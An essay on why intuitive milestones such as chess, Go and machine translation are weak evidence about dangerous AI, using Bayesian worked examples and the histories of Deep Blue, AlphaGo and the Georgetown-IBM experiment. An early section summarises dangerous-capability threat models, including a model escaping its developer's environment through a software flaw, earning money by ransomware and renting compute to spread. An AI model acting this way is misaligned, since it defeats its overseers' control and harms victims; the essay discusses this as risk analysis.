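# Why intuitive capability milestones mislead forecasts of dangerous AI

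## What a milestone is supposed to tell a forecaster

People have long judged the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) by feats such as winning at chess, translating a text or holding a conversation. They judge its danger by the same feats, usually reasoning either "it beat the champion, so we should worry" or "it cannot change a nappy, so we need not". The nappy test is no longer only a figure of speech, since one was recently proposed for humanoid robots. Both arguments use a single feat to forecast AI as a whole.

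A capability milestone is a named feat that people treat as evidence about AI in general when a machine first achieves it. Researchers use milestones fairly neutrally, as events to put dates on. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for instance, compares surveys from 2016 and 2019 in which machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach a set of milestones. For each milestone, it reports the year by which they gave AI a 50% chance of reaching it.

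An intuitive milestone is a capability milestone that people choose because the feat seems to demand intelligence or humanity in a person, not because it is derived from a way AI could do harm. Chess is the classic example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of marker to governments as a reason to revisit their plans: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Few people would pick these as the essence of being human, but they bear directly on how fast AI could advance. The milestones that mislead forecasts of dangerous AI are mostly intuitive ones.

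### Dangerous capabilities and threat models

A dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI system, or someone using it, cause large-scale harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) contains an influential list of nine. It counts harm as extreme if it is on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or if it disrupts the social and political order to a comparable degree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, and *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, share a definition that still names eight of the nine capabilities, omitting only long-horizon planning.

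Five kinds of ability come up again and again:

- Hacking means finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and then working inside the victim's network without detection.
- Help with biological or chemical weapons matters chiefly because it lowers the expertise an attacker needs; one company threshold, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, is a model whose help would let a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent.
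- Large-scale persuasion is the ability to shift the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations, or of a few powerful people, often through long conversations in which they do not notice the influence.
- Acting without supervision covers long plans that a system carries out alone, including plans to obtain money and computing power or to escape human oversight.
- Automating AI research does its harm at one remove. Amazon's safety framework, as *Unmitigated?* quotes it, warns that such automation could speed the arrival of models with the other abilities, hacking and weapons among them.

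*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests recent models for all five, and for deception and collusion between AI systems as well. Lists differ mainly in how much they include. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, even though an attacker would want them. The European Union's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists fourteen capabilities, the last of which is the ability to control physical systems. Official thinking about risk therefore does include physical skill, but skill at board games and skill with infants have no entries of their own.

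An AI system can have a dangerous capability without causing harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, since the outcome also depends on the people involved, their targets and the surroundings. A threat model describes, step by step, how a particular harm would come about and what abilities it would require. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also puts a number on each step, partly because claims that use vague words such as "significantly" are hard to prove wrong. Usage of the term varies slightly between fields, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that "threat" implies an attacker, whereas some AI risks involve none. For judging milestones, a threat model is more useful if it can also cover harms without an attacker.

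Self-proliferation is one of the nine abilities on the 2023 list. As Shevlane and colleagues describe it, a model breaks out of the environment in which its developer runs it, perhaps through a software flaw. It earns money from online piecework or ransomware, then rents computing power to run many other AI systems. A forecaster can ask how close present systems are to managing each step. None of the steps involves chess, so a chess victory can bear on this harm only indirectly, as a sign of some wider ability that the steps do require.

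Milestones are worth considering because they can be indirectly linked to dangerous abilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that the same trends that improve everyday performance may also bring dangerous abilities. For example, a system that writes better code might also write code to replicate itself. If one broad improvement drives both the milestone and the dangerous ability, then reaching the milestone is evidence of the danger, and that evidence is stronger the more closely the two are correlated.

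### Warning and reassurance

People treat a milestone as a warning that danger is near once AI has reached it, and as reassurance that danger is far off while AI has not. These two inferences rest on different assumptions, though people often treat one as implying the other. The warning assumes that a machine is unlikely to reach the milestone unless dangerous abilities are close behind, while the reassurance assumes that dangerous abilities are unlikely to arrive before the milestone is reached.

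The warning and the reassurance also fail in different ways. If a machine can do the feat without being anywhere near dangerous, the warning is a false alarm. If danger can come without the feat, the reassurance leads people to miss the danger because they are waiting for a signal that won't come first.

Yann LeCun, then a senior researcher at Meta, offered a well-known reassurance in 2024. After a researcher leaving OpenAI spoke of the need to learn how to control ultra-intelligent AI, LeCun answered that the field first needed at least "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* repeats the remark from The Wall Street Journal. LeCun had reasons for choosing a cat, which has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning. Planning does appear on lists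 of dangerous capabilities.

A system can lag behind a cat in its grasp of physical space and still be good at breaking into computers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), whose evidence runs to December 2025, reports that leading systems struggled to count objects in an image and to reason about physical space, but that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Someone who was waiting for cat-level physical sense before worrying about cyberattacks would have waited too long. This does not refute LeCun, whose remark was about systems much smarter than people, but it does show that the comparison offers little reassurance about narrower dangers.

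Forecasters also have reason to be cautious about taking reassurance from an ability that a model lacks. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply it. For example, a person can mix chemicals by following instructions from a program that may be unable to mix them itself.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments whose two sides match the two errors, false alarms and missed dangers, fairly well. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. False alarms also do slower damage, because people who have heard several are less inclined to listen to the next. For the harms listed above, though, a missed danger will usually do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution. That is a reason to require stronger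 evidence for a reassurance than for a warning, but people tend to do the opposite in everyday talk.

### How far a milestone should move a forecast

Bayes' rule is the standard method for working out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. A forecaster begins with the odds of the claim before the evidence arrived and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false:

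odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ probability of the observation if the claim is false)

A likelihood ratio of 10 is strong evidence for the claim, and a ratio of one tenth is equally strong evidence against it. If the ratio is 1, even an astonishing milestone should not change the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that some dangerous capability will arrive within two years. If it will, she thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine will reach a certain milestone in the same two years. If it won't, she puts the chance of reaching the milestone at 60%, because ordinary commercial progress may well lead to the milestone anyway. These figures are invented, but they suit a milestone that most people would call good. Applied to 1,000 imaginary futures, they give the following counts.

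| | Milestone reached | Milestone not reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger arrives | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No danger | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

Machines reach the milestone in 630 of these futures, and danger arrives in 90 of those, so the forecast should rise from 10% to about 14%. In the 370 futures without the milestone, danger arrives in 10, so the forecast should fall to about 3%. Calculating with odds gives the same answers. The starting odds of danger are 1 to 9. Reaching the milestone has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which changes the odds to 1 to 6. Not reaching it has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, which changes the starting odds to 1 to 36.

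The rise to 14% strikes most people as too small, because a world on the way to dangerous AI would very probably pass this milestone. The size of the rise depends on the ratio of that probability to the probability of passing the milestone anyway, which people who have just watched a machine do something remarkable seldom consider. Here the milestone is more likely than not to be passed anyway, so six in seven of the alarms are false.

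In this example, the absence of the feat is more informative than its arrival. That would support the nappy argument if dangerous AI nearly always had to master nappy-changing first. The effect depends entirely on the 0.9 probability that a machine reaches the milestone if danger is coming. Suppose that probability were 0.3, and the probability of reaching it without danger were 0.2. The likelihood ratio for reaching the milestone would still be 1.5, and reaching it would still raise the forecast from 10% to about 14%. But missing it would lower the forecast only to about 9%, because 70 of every 100 dangerous futures would arrive without the milestone. Two milestones can therefore be equally good as warnings but differ greatly as reassurance, so a forecaster has to argue for each use separately.

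The fall to 3% applies when the milestone stays out of reach for the whole two years, but the "yet" in the everyday claim covers only the present. Knowing that no machine can do the feat today is much weaker evidence, because the feat and the danger may both arrive next spring. How reassuring today's failure is depends on how long before the danger the feat would arrive, which the everyday claim doesn't specify.

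Small changes in probability can still matter for decisions. If the harm in question would kill tens of thousands of people, a 10% chance may justify expensive precautions before any milestone is reached, and even a 3% chance deserves attention. Evidence can also accumulate, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers combine several imperfect signals rather than rely on one definitive measure. Three independent milestones, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise a 10% probability to about 27%. But independence is a strong assumption, because if one jump in computing power produces all three feats, the second and third add little evidence to the first.

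All of this assumes that a forecaster can name the milestone, recognise its arrival and estimate both halves of the ratio, and intuitive milestones make each of these hard. Engineers may build a machine that achieves a feat with little of the general ability people use for it, as they did with chess and Go. Machines may acquire a skill such as translation gradually, so that observers never agree on a date. Once a machine has succeeded, people tend to stop counting the feat as a sign of intelligence and so ignore the warning they had planned to heed. The difficulty of a task for people is also a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. Fortune (2025) reported speakers at its own conference warning that robots that can do a backflip may still have trouble with stairs. Forecasters also misjudge dates, and a milestone that requires several abilities is reached only when the slowest of them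 arrives. Caring for a baby or a frail adult may depend on touch, balance and trust, which a system would not need to attack a power grid from a data centre.

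## Chess and Go: the goal was reached by an unexpected route

Skill at chess is fair evidence of wider ability in a person. A strong player has usually spent years studying lost games, planning under pressure and working out what opponents intend, and someone who can do all that can usually learn to do much else. A machine that finds equally good moves by another method doesn't provide the same evidence. *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, an essay on how people judge AI's successes, traces the old faith in chess to the belief that the human way was the only way to play really well, which led people to conclude that a winning machine would need all the abilities a human player uses.

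That assumption determines the likelihood ratio. If only a generally intelligent machine can win, a win is overwhelming evidence of general intelligence. Once engineers find a narrower method, a win becomes likely whether or not general intelligence is near, and the ratio falls towards 1. Engineers found narrower methods for both chess and Go, but the one for Go proved much more useful beyond the game.

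### What people expected of a chess champion

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the basic plan for a chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), when hardly any computers existed to run it. He gave several reasons for starting with chess. One was that people generally believe skilful play requires "thinking", so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow their concept of it. Shannon also hoped that work on chess would help with other problems, including translation, military decisions and the orchestration of melodies.

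In a 1957 lecture that Simon delivered for them both, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. They also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. They published the lecture in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from it.

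Simon and Newell expected a chess champion to be one result of a much larger change. They believed they were discovering how people use rules of thumb to decide where to look for a solution when no systematic procedure exists, and that they could program computers to do the same. They predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would then grow, "in a visible future", until it matched the range the human mind could handle. In a paper on chess programs from the same year, they and their colleague J. C. Shaw suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

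The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought a program would need general intelligence to beat every human player at chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he predicted that no program that could only play chess would manage it. Programs might one day do so, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", which might get bored with the game and ask to talk about poetry. On this view, a program that became chess champion would have to be generally intelligent, and as long as people still won at chess, nobody needed to worry about a machine with a mind like theirs.

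### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion, used a far faster version of Shannon's plan. Such a program lists every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on, which produces a branching tree of possible games. Shannon estimated that there are around 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, too many to follow to the end, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached.

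The scoring formula is called an evaluation function. A simple one adds up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, then adjusts the total for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program works back from these scores, assuming each side will choose its best move. In a small example from Shannon, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6. White should choose the move that guarantees +1, even if the other two could gain more against a careless opponent.

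Programmers also found ways to skip most of the tree, a technique called pruning. Suppose the program has established that one move is worth +1 and starts on another. As soon as it finds a reply that reduces the new move to −7, it can drop that move without examining any more replies, because a competent opponent would choose that reply or a stronger one. With about 35 legal moves a turn, looking ahead seven moves by each side means more than a billion trillion outcomes, which pruning can reduce to 50 or 60 billion, according to the New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997).

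Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, roughly the average time for a move. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) put Kasparov's rate at two positions a second. Hoane and Hsu (2001), two of the machine's builders, credited its success to many chess-only chips working in parallel, a complex evaluation function, a database of grandmasters' games, and techniques for searching some lines more deeply than others.

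Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, had beaten Deep Blue's predecessor in 1989. Afflictor's *The Computer Has Caused Garry To Act In Strange Ways* reports that he believed a computer could never beat him. In the first game of a match in February 1996, Deep Blue gave up a pawn, and Kasparov could see no forced way for it to win the pawn back. Kasparov (1996), in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". He later learned that the machine had calculated every line up to the point where it regained the pawn six moves later, so by its calculations it had sacrificed nothing. Kasparov had recognised a move he might have made himself and assumed that something like his own judgement had produced it.

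Kasparov won that match but lost the next, in May 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5. In *Brave New Chess World*, Chabris describes how Deep Blue's play in the second game shocked the commentators, its own developers and, most of all, Kasparov, who suspected that people were secretly helping the machine. As in 1996, he inferred human thought from human-looking moves, but this time he attributed it to a hidden person.

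Some press reactions treated Deep Blue's results as momentous, and others dismissed them. TIME called Kasparov's single loss in 1996 "species-defining". Westword, a Denver weekly, compared Deep Blue to a washer-dryer. After the 1997 match, a Washington Examiner commentary said that computers only calculate and do not think, but added that machines "are not supposed to play this way".

### What the experts concluded from chess

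By the time of the 1996 match, Hofstadter no longer believed that chess required thought. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he called Deep Blue's first win a watershed that had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. He said a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings.

Hofstadter's revision was largely justified, even if it could look like moving the goalposts, as people often do once a machine has matched a feat they counted as intelligence. He had learned something about how a machine could play chess. Davis, a computer scientist writing between the two matches, pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer a question as simple as "What is checkmate?" It could only produce extraordinarily good moves.

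In the same newspaper report, Simon still called what Deep Blue did thinking because, like people, it recognised some possibilities as useless and discarded them, though with a different balance between this and sheer calculation. But he conceded that he had not foreseen how large a part brute force would play. Two years later, in an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology and wrote that he would make them again in the same position. His date for chess was thirty years too early. He had also expected a program to become champion by imitating the selective way people search, but this played a smaller part than he had supposed.

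In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997), an AI researcher at Yale, agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but he blamed its narrowness rather than its "blind" search. It could not even recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He thought the complaint about blind search was mistaken, because any explanation of intelligence must reduce it to small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and the billions of neurons in a brain would look just as blind. Like Hofstadter, he used the comparison with flight, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly.

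Forecasters don't need to settle whether Deep Blue was thinking. What else its method could do matters much more for predicting what machines will do next. Deep Blue could only play chess, so people who had treated a computer chess champion as a warning sign should have stopped doing so.

*Reframing the "AI Effect"* correctly observes that a narrow system mastered chess and that this implies nothing about progress towards a general one. It then concludes that people can stop worrying about a superintelligence taking over the world, which doesn't follow. Finding that a piece of evidence is worthless is a reason to return a forecast to where it stood before that evidence, but not to lower it further.

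### Forecasts about Go

Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, had wondered in the 1996 newspaper report whether Go would become "the new arbitrary measure". Go players take turns placing identical stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Less than three months after Kasparov's defeat, The New York Times explained why Deep Blue's method would fail in Go. A player has about 200 possible moves on average, so even with pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to search to the same depth for a single move.

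Go positions were also hard to evaluate. A chess program can get a rough idea of who is ahead by adding up the pieces, but no simple formula works for Go, where one well-placed stone can give the opponent a large structure. Expert players judge positions by recognising patterns they find hard to describe. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, told the newspaper that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program would have to "play smart like a person". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and fan of the game, thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans, or even longer. The article said that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign of AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

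This argument about Go repeated the old one about chess. Within about a decade, researchers had found a way for programs to play respectable Go without relying on human judgement. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes the method, Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, the program plays out the rest of the game many times with random legal moves for both sides and counts the wins. If it wins 73% of the random games after move A but only 54% after move B, then A looks better. The program builds its search tree unevenly, running most of its simulations on promising lines and a few on neglected ones in case they are better than they look.

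By July 2014 this method had brought the best programs to the level of a very strong amateur, although progress had slowed in the preceding years. Schaeffer and colleagues believed that their own program would eventually match human grandmasters, but they gave no date. They spoke cheerfully of "intelligence-free artificial intelligence". Rémi Coulom, the author of the leading program Crazy Stone, estimated "maybe ten years" in *The Mystery of Go* (2014). The same article recalls that Feng-hsiung Hsu, of the Deep Blue team, had given a similar figure in 2007, but he dismissed Monte Carlo methods and expected brute force to win again.

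David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, won two bets that no program would beat him. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalls predicting that a program would first win a match against a reigning chess champion in 1997. He had been telling people that Go would take until about 2035.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Feat | Forecast | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | World champion at chess | By 1967 | 1997 |
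| Levy | 1980s | Match win over the chess champion | 1997 | 1997 |
| Hut | 1997 | Beating humans at Go | Perhaps 2097 or later | 2016 |
| Levy | From the mid-1990s | Champion level at Go | About 2035 | 2016 |
| Hsu | 2007 | Champion level at Go | About 2017 | 2016 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Champion level at Go | About 2024 | 2016 |

Simon and Newell's predicted date for chess was far too early, while most of the forecasters' dates for Go were too late. Hsu's date for Go was the closest, even though he was wrong about the method, so an accurate date is little evidence that a forecaster understands how the feat will be achieved.

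### How AlphaGo won

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) presented games as a testing ground for flexible algorithms that could tackle problems much as humans do. The program kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions of internal numbers instead of following rules a programmer has written.

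The policy network suggested moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict 57% of the players' moves. DeepMind then had versions of the network play one another and adjusted them to favour moves that led to wins.

DeepMind trained the value network to estimate who would win from a given position, using games that AlphaGo's networks had played among themselves. It served as the evaluation function that nobody had managed to write by hand.

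During a game, the policy network directed the tree search towards a small number of plausible moves, which reduced the breadth of the search. The value network reduced its depth by letting it assess a line of play without following it to the end. AlphaGo combined the value network's estimates with the results of quick simulated games and played the move the search had explored most.

Scientific American reported in January 2016 that AlphaGo had won all but one of 495 games against other programs. It had also beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, in a private match the previous October. Cauwet and Teytaud wrote in *Human vs Machine*, just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, that the field had not expected such progress for another ten years or so. Lee, a South Korean and one of the greatest players of his generation, predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but AlphaGo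 won 4–1. It lost only the fourth game, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move so odd that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. Its policy network, which was trained on human games and helped to find the move, put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. In 1996, Kasparov had mistaken a move produced by pure calculation for human intuition. In both cases, how the move looked was a poor guide to the process that had produced it.

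Reactions were strongest in East Asia, where Go has a standing that chess never had in the West. Within days of the match, the South Korean government announced about one trillion won (then roughly $860 million) for AI research over five years. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later described AlphaGo's victories as China's "Sputnik moment", and in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The match was also big news in Europe and North America, but no Western government responded on that scale at the time. Some people there who already worried about AI became more worried, because they had thought of Go as one of the last things machines would manage before something much more serious. The governments that reacted most strongly mainly responded by building more AI, which is not the response that people who propose milestones as alarms intend.

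### Why Go was the better evidence

AlphaGo was about as narrow as Deep Blue. It could not explain its moves or play any other game, and McDermott's complaint about chess would have applied equally to it. But the two differed as evidence of AI progress, because AlphaGo's methods could be applied to a wider range of problems.

Deep Blue combined search with a handwritten evaluation function, a method that had already worked for checkers and Othello. But programmers had to supply new knowledge for each game, and Schaeffer and colleagues called the resulting programs "idiot savants". Search was a standard technique outside games long before 1997, and Deep Blue's particular contribution, custom chess chips and a finely tuned evaluation function for chess, had little use elsewhere. Shannon had hoped that a chess machine would open the way to translation and music, but Deep Blue's approach did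 not.

DeepMind, by contrast, later removed most of the Go-specific parts of its system. In October 2017 it announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and learned only from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). Two months later, AlphaZero applied the same algorithm to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

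AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, 1/2,500 of Deep Blue's rate. So a machine could also play superb chess by searching very selectively, much as Simon had expected. But this came sixty years after his forecast and two decades after Deep Blue had beaten the world champion by brute force.

The same family of methods also worked outside games. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated matrix multiplication as a single-player game and found faster procedures than those already known for some matrix sizes. AlphaProof, which learned to write formal mathematical proofs using an algorithm based on AlphaZero's, was part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Developers now also train language models on programming and mathematics by reinforcement learning, the general technique of strengthening behaviour that earns a reward.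 Programming is much closer to a dangerous capability such as hacking than any board game is.

In each of these problems, as in Go, a computer can check with little computation whether an attempt has succeeded. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. Persuading a voter or running a company has neither. AlphaGo's success in 2016 was therefore good evidence that learning would make a lot of progress on tasks a computer could score, but weaker evidence about other tasks.

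Defenders of milestones can fairly say that Go was a better sign of progress in AI than chess. People correctly said in the 1990s that Go would require pattern recognition. In 2002, Fotland predicted that a strong Go program would teach researchers more about making computers think like people than chess had (recorded in the Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*, 2002).

Go could easily have turned out to be a poor milestone, though. In 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues expected random simulation with a little added knowledge to reach champion level eventually. Had it done so before anyone tried large neural networks, the headline would have been the same, but the win would have revealed no more about general learning than Deep Blue's had. Nobody could tell in advance how informative a win at Go would be, because that depended on a method that did not yet exist. After both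 the chess and Go victories, the public heard much the same story, that a machine had beaten humanity at its most intellectual game. That story did not explain how the machine had won, which is what a forecaster needed to know.

### How much notice the games gave

Machines took decades to cross the range of human ability in both games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures this with Elo ratings, which are calculated from players' results. A beginner scores about 800, and the best human on record reached 2882. AI Impacts dates beginner-level play to 1957 and superhuman play to 49 years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. The early ratings are uncertain because they come from a published graph that gives no sources. AI Impacts does not use Deep Blue's 1997 win as the end date because one short match did not establish that Deep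 Blue was the stronger player overall. For Go, Grace estimates more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017.

Few people would be alarmed by a program that plays like a beginner, so these figures don't mean that society will always have decades to prepare while a machine climbs from beginner to champion. The useful warning is the time between a level that gets attention and the level that matters, and it differed sharply between the two games.

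The chess program Belle earned the rank of master in the United States in 1983, fourteen years before Kasparov's defeat. Programs improved fairly steadily as computers got faster, which is how Levy could name the right year. Even so, McDermott told his students after the 1996 match that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans, but Kasparov lost about a year later.

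In 1997, Hut described Go programs as weak enough for a newcomer to beat after a few months' study. They took 17 years to reach the level of a very strong amateur, in 2014, and then only 20 months to beat Lee Sedol. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have put that win far too late, because the trend came from programs that used handwritten knowledge and random simulation, and AlphaGo added another method. The public had even less warning, because DeepMind played Fan Hui in private and announced the result on 27 January 2016, six weeks before the first game in Seoul.

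AlphaZero's four hours of training came after years of research and used an enormous amount of computing power. They still show that once a method exists, applying it to a related problem may take almost no time. Chess programs also kept improving after they surpassed the human champion. By July 2020 the best one had a rating of 3558, nearly 700 points above the highest rating any person had reached.

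### Hofstadter's change of mind

For years after 1997, Hofstadter maintained that we could learn nothing about minds from chess machines. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asked in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, arguing that its play didn't explain how Kasparov understood a chessboard.

Hofstadter had changed his view by the time of an interview published in June 2023, which *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes. He had once thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Then goals he had considered unreachable "started toppling". He listed Kasparov's defeat, the Go programs, better translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and even poetry. He now thought that machines might soon surpass people, perhaps in five years, perhaps in twenty, which terrified him. But he said the new systems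 still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, and The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that treating them as reliable authorities would be "a deep mistake".

In 1996 Hofstadter said the chess match had nothing to do with intelligence, but in 2023 he described it as the first in a series of shocks. The two judgements can be reconciled. A victory in one narrow field meant little by itself, but a run of successes in such different fields was hard to explain unless some broader improvement lay behind the later ones. The route had also surprised him again. Signals pass through a language model's network in only one direction, and he had never imagined that such a design could produce deep thinking.

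## Translation and conversation: passed by degrees, with no agreed date

Unlike the machine victories at chess and Go, machine success at translation and conversation has no exact date, although people were discussing both as tests of machines by the early 1950s. A game of chess ends with a result that both sides accept. A translation may be good enough to tell a chemist whether a paper is worth reading but too poor to publish. A chatbot may fool a stranger in a two-minute chat and still fail to convince a suspicious expert who has two hours to question it.

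Machines reach milestones like translation and conversation in weak forms first and stronger forms later. Critics can fairly say that the early successes aren't real translation or conversation. Later successes then look like small improvements on something people have heard about many times. Someone who decided in 1954 to start worrying about AI once it could translate would never have had a clear date to start.

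### Six rules and 250 words

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and a computer printed English translations, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that the team from IBM and Georgetown University had given the machine only six rules and a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings, and had prepared some sixty sentences, most of them about organic chemistry.

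The rules relied on neighbouring words and endings. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". Its dictionary entry had a code that made the machine check the next entry, and the ending *-a* had a code that selected "angle".

Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who had started the project, forecast that machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be achieved "five, perhaps three, years hence". The forecast was too vague to check, since an important functional area could be railway timetables or diplomatic letters, though people remember it as a famous failure. Plumb (1954), covering the event for The New York Times, wrote that the Georgetown scholars hoped to complete even the "literary" end of the system in three to five years.

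### Bar-Hillel's argument

The rule for *ugl-* was a small-scale version of an older idea. In a 1949 memorandum to some 200 acquaintances, the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that one could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician and the first full-time researcher in machine translation, thought this worked for intelligent readers but not for computers.

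Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, built his case on a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." The argument has five premises:

1. Any competent reader knows at once that this pen is a playpen and not something to write with.
2. Nearby words don't settle the question. A rule that chooses the writing pen whenever "inkstand" is close by gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.
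3. Readers settle it because they know how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.
4. Nobody can give a computer this kind of knowledge. It would need a "universal encyclopedia", and there is no end to the facts that people know. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.
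5. Sentences like this one occur at least occasionally in real texts.

Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine working alone would not match a qualified translator in the foreseeable future, so a human editor would have to correct its output. In places he claimed more, writing that no "existing or imaginable" program could work out what "pen" meant in the story.

Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how much of the problem had been solved. A program might cut the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, and its designers would think they had nearly finished. He called this the "80% fallacy" and expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the rest. Anyone watching a milestone approach by degrees can easily make the same mistake, because a weak pass is poor evidence of how far away a strong one is.

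Margaret Masterman, who led a language research group in Cambridge, replied to an early version of the argument by defending a different goal, translation that was fully automatic but only "reasonably idiomatic" (Masterman, 1959). So five years after the first demonstration, researchers already disagreed about what would count as success.

The American agencies that paid for the research then asked a committee, ALPAC, to review it. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It found no shortage of human translators and no prospect of useful machine translation soon, and most American funding stopped. Yet scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were already using rough output from a Georgetown system to find out what Russian papers contained. From 1977 a Canadian system called METEO translated weather bulletins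 into French every day with little human correction. Machines had reached Masterman's goal for a few kinds of text, and METEO had nearly reached Bar-Hillel's for weather bulletins.

### From statistics to "human parity"

Around 1990 researchers at IBM stopped writing rules and let a computer learn from texts that already existed in two languages, such as the records of the Canadian parliament. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* that gave the largest value of

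P(*e*) × P(*f* given *e*)

P(*e*) measures how likely the sentence is as English, which the program estimated from large amounts of English text. P(*f* given *e*) measures how likely a translator would be to turn that English sentence into the French one, which it estimated from the paired texts. Nobody entered any facts about the world, but the estimates reflected some because sentences that describe ordinary situations are more common than sentences that describe absurd ones.

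Google opened a free statistical translation service in 2006 and began switching it to neural networks in 2016. A neural system converts the source sentence into lists of numbers and generates the translation one word or word fragment at a time, using the whole sentence as context, rather than assembling the translation from stored phrases.

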